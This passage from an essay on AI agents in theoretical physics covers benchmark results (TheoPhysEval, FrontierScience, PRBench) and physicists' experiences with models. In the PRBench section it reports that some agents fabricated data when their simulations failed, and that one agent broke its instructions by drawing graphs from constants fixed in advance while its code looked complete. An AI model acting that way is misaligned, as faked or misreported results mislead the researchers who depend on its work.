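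Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote one of the wrong answers. He told Kagan-Kans that he now sends Astra one of his old papers every day and gets comments on nearly all of them.

The experts had the last word and changed an answer only after finding their own mistake, so Tabarrok goes too far in concluding that the AI's answers became the standard for testing the experts. But the experts rechecked their answers only where Astra disagreed, so a mistake that Astra shared would have gone unnoticed. Two independent solvers would rarely arrive at the same wrong decimal number, but some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so their answers may not have been fully independent of the models'.

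The grading was also somewhat lenient. Two questions turned out not to specify all their conventions, and the team accepted the agents' choices. If Astra had received no credit for either question, it would still have scored 94%.

### The problem that no agent solved

The one problem that defeated every agent runs backwards. It shows a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. The equation must have no more than five terms, round-number coefficients between −1,000 and 1,000, and no derivative of order greater than 1. It must also be *autonomous*, meaning that time doesn't appear in it explicitly. The contributor had drawn the curve from this equation:

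f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

This equation is unusual because it involves the curve's past, whereas in a more familiar equation the slope depends only on the curve's present height. D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, which lie between a function and its ordinary rate of change and depend on the curve's whole past. The term 500 f(t − 1) depends on the height one unit of time earlier.

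The contributor set the height before time zero to −1.1. During the first unit of time, the delayed term is therefore 500 × (−1.1) = −550, which cancels the constant 550. After that, the two terms no longer cancel, and the slope jumps by about 550. If the plot's scale makes the jump visible, it is a clue that something from one unit earlier has just taken effect.

Chandra and colleagues admit that the question may seem unfair because it stretches the meaning of "differential equation". They kept it because researchers sometimes have to drop an assumption to make sense of their data. Other equations fit the curve too, and the team would have accepted any that matched it well by eye. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it didn't search thoroughly enough to find the numbers. One trick question can't establish a general weakness in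 working backwards from data. That would take a few dozen such problems with less room for wordplay.

### What this adds to exam scores

Recall of published answers can explain very little of Astra's result, because as far as the team knows, none of the answers was public at the time. Some contributors had help from AI, and a company might train models on those conversations. This is the main remaining way the answers could have leaked, but it could hardly account for 49 problems.

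The result is also good evidence that models can apply methods to new cases, at a much more advanced level than olympiad problems require. It is much more consistent with the corrected CritPt scores than with the original ones.

The calculations did not, however, require stretching existing methods very far. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, which use known techniques to extend a known result. Supervisors often set new graduate students similar exercises.

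The team also points out that such a calculation comes late in research. Physicists first build a theory, then choose a question about it, then turn the question into something they can calculate. A TheoPhysEval problem begins after these steps, much as an exam question comes with the early stages of problem solving already done. When a calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler one that is equally interesting. In the team's experience, agents do this poorly, and when asked to propose their own problems, they dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

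### Tasks closer to research

GPT-5.2 scored far lower on the research part of OpenAI's FrontierScience than on the olympiad part, and the gap seems to measure the difference between solving problems and doing research. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues describe the research tasks as pieces of a project that would take a scientist at least three to five hours. TheoPhysEval's problems often take longer, so length alone can't explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse than Astra later did. Astra is also a much newer model, and FrontierScience answers are also graded on their reasoning. The contributors discarded or rewrote research tasks on which OpenAI's own models did well, which lowers those models' scores. Only 20 of the 60 public research tasks are in physics, and in all of them the author has already chosen the question.

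Open problems are a harder test. Ansari and colleagues tried agents on several, and the agents fully solved none. Most physicists would fail too, since even specialists haven't solved these problems. Sous, one of the team, says that an agent working on a research project drifts, makes inconsistent choices, forgets what it has established, and struggles to find the next meaningful step even though it knows the mechanics.

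A third kind of task is to reproduce published work. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 physics papers and asked them to write the code from scratch and reproduce the numbers. The team chose papers whose main results come from computer simulation, although fessus's Substack post *AI Is Bad at Physics* describes them as experimental.

The best agent used GPT-5.3-Codex and scored 34% overall.

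| What the grader marked | Weight | Best agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the paper's method | 5% | 78% |
| Correct code | 30% | 43% |
| Accurate numbers | 60% | 21% |
| Handing in everything the task asked for | 5% | 92% |

Different weights would have raised the overall figure considerably, but they wouldn't have changed the finding that no agent fully reproduced any paper, which the team defines as scoring above 90% in all four categories.

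Many failures began with a small slip that produced no error message. In a task about very short laser pulses, an agent left out one step that reorders the data. This shifted the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, so the results showed almost nothing. In another task, the paper used k for the strength of the force that binds quarks, but the agent read it as κ, a different quantity in modern versions of the calculation.

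Other failures had more to do with physics. One paper models an atomic nucleus with equations in which the particles help to create the field they move in. The agent used a fixed field instead. Its value for the nucleus's total binding energy was reasonably accurate, but its energies for individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the allowed error was 0.5 million. In the worst cases, an agent whose simulation failed made up the data. One agent wrote a program that looked complete, then violated its instructions by drawing its graphs from decay formulas with constants it had fixed in advance.

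Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never tested their code on a simple case with a known answer or traced a strange result back to its cause. Physicists rely on these checks because a simulation can run without errors and still give a wrong result.

The zero is already out of date. fessus suspects that an outdated model and poorly designed agent software caused many of the failures. The choice of software mattered, since GPT-5.3-Codex scored 28.5% with a different program. Newer models also write scientific code much better, judging by GPT-5.6 Sol's 92% on the corrected SciCode problems. TheoPhysEval includes four linked problems on calculating the electronic structure of atoms and materials, and Astra solved all four on a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory. Astra would probably reproduce at least some of the PRBench papers, but finding out how many would require a new run.

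### What physicists have done with AI

Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in particle physics without editing any files himself. In his essay for Anthropic, he says this produced a serious paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. It took more than 110 drafts. He found the model tireless and eager to please, but so sloppy that only someone who knew the field could judge whether its work was right.

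Other results from early 2026 appear in Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, which describes agent software for theoretical physics. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro helped physicists find certain scattering amplitudes for gluons and gravitons. Physicists use these amplitudes to calculate how likely a collision is to have a given outcome.

The largest result so far is a mathematical proof by OpenAI's AI, in autumn 2026, that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. This theory underlies the modern account of the nuclear forces. The proof is 1,147 pages long and has passed expert review. *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI and physics from 虎嗅网, says many physicists see the proof as support for something they already took for granted. It also says that physics is 6 to 12 months behind mathematics in its use of AI, and that AI has made no generally recognised major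 discovery in physics. The article mentions a quantum gravity proposal that a researcher developed with Astra. No experiment or computer check can yet show whether the proposal is right.

A later article, 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), describes an open problem about black holes that Anthropic says Claude solved. It also reports that submissions to the main online archive for high-energy theory have risen by about 30% in a year, after two decades in which no annual rise exceeded 8%. Physicists are clearly using AI tools on a large scale, though more papers don't necessarily mean more understanding.

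Some of the best-known theorists are among them. Edward Witten has credited Opus in recent papers, and Juan Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that he uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches. Another physicist reported that Opus 5.5 took 10 hours to recreate the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand. That is weaker evidence than TheoPhysEval, because the model may have seen the thesis or papers based on it. Karch keeps agents running day and night on a free subscription from OpenAI.

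These accounts mostly agree that the models are good at calculation. Maldacena values them for calculations that "in the past were maybe too long", which are also the kind on which Astra scores highest. Raju doesn't plan a second version of TheoPhysEval because he thinks models have reached the limit of well-defined calculations that people can do. The next step would be open research, where there is no known answer to grade against.

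### Poor judgement or trouble with long projects

Many physicists think the models lack judgement about what matters, which would explain why an agent can solve almost any stated problem in a day's work but has made no major discovery. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) made a similar criticism earlier, arguing that models lacked physical intuition and that physics needed specially trained agents because better prompts wouldn't be enough. General-purpose agents have since achieved near-perfect scores on TheoPhysEval using ordinary consumer software. These results make the argument out of date for calculation, but they don't show whether models can judge which approximation suits a new problem, because that choice has usually already been made in a TheoPhysEval question.

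However, taste in research problems is a poor measure of understanding. Physicists agree only roughly on which problems are interesting, and many who understand their subject well work on questions that others chose. An agent with dull ideas for projects might still understand exactly why each step of a calculation is valid.

The other reading is that agents have trouble with long projects of any kind. Forgetting earlier results and making inconsistent choices would spoil a project in any subject. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar trouble when agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents handled the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. If this reading is right, the shortfall is weak evidence about models' understanding of physics, and it may not last. In September 2026, Raju reported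 that leading models could solve about 60% of the TheoPhysEval problems. A month later the best score was 98%, although part of that rise came from corrected answers.

Length can't fully explain agents' trouble with long projects either, because agents have completed long proofs in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm each stage. A physicist who doubts a simulation must instead check whether its result makes sense in a case that is already understood, and the PRBench agents rarely did this. Some of the trouble may therefore come from a lack of physical judgement, which does more damage the longer an agent works unchecked.

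Short tasks could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could describe a real system and ask which of three effects a physicist may safely neglect, or show a plausible but wrong graph and ask what to check first. Each task would take minutes, so an agent couldn't fail by losing track of a long project. If agents did well on these tasks but still failed at month-long ones, their main problem would be managing the work. The problem would be their understanding of physics if they failed the short tasks too.
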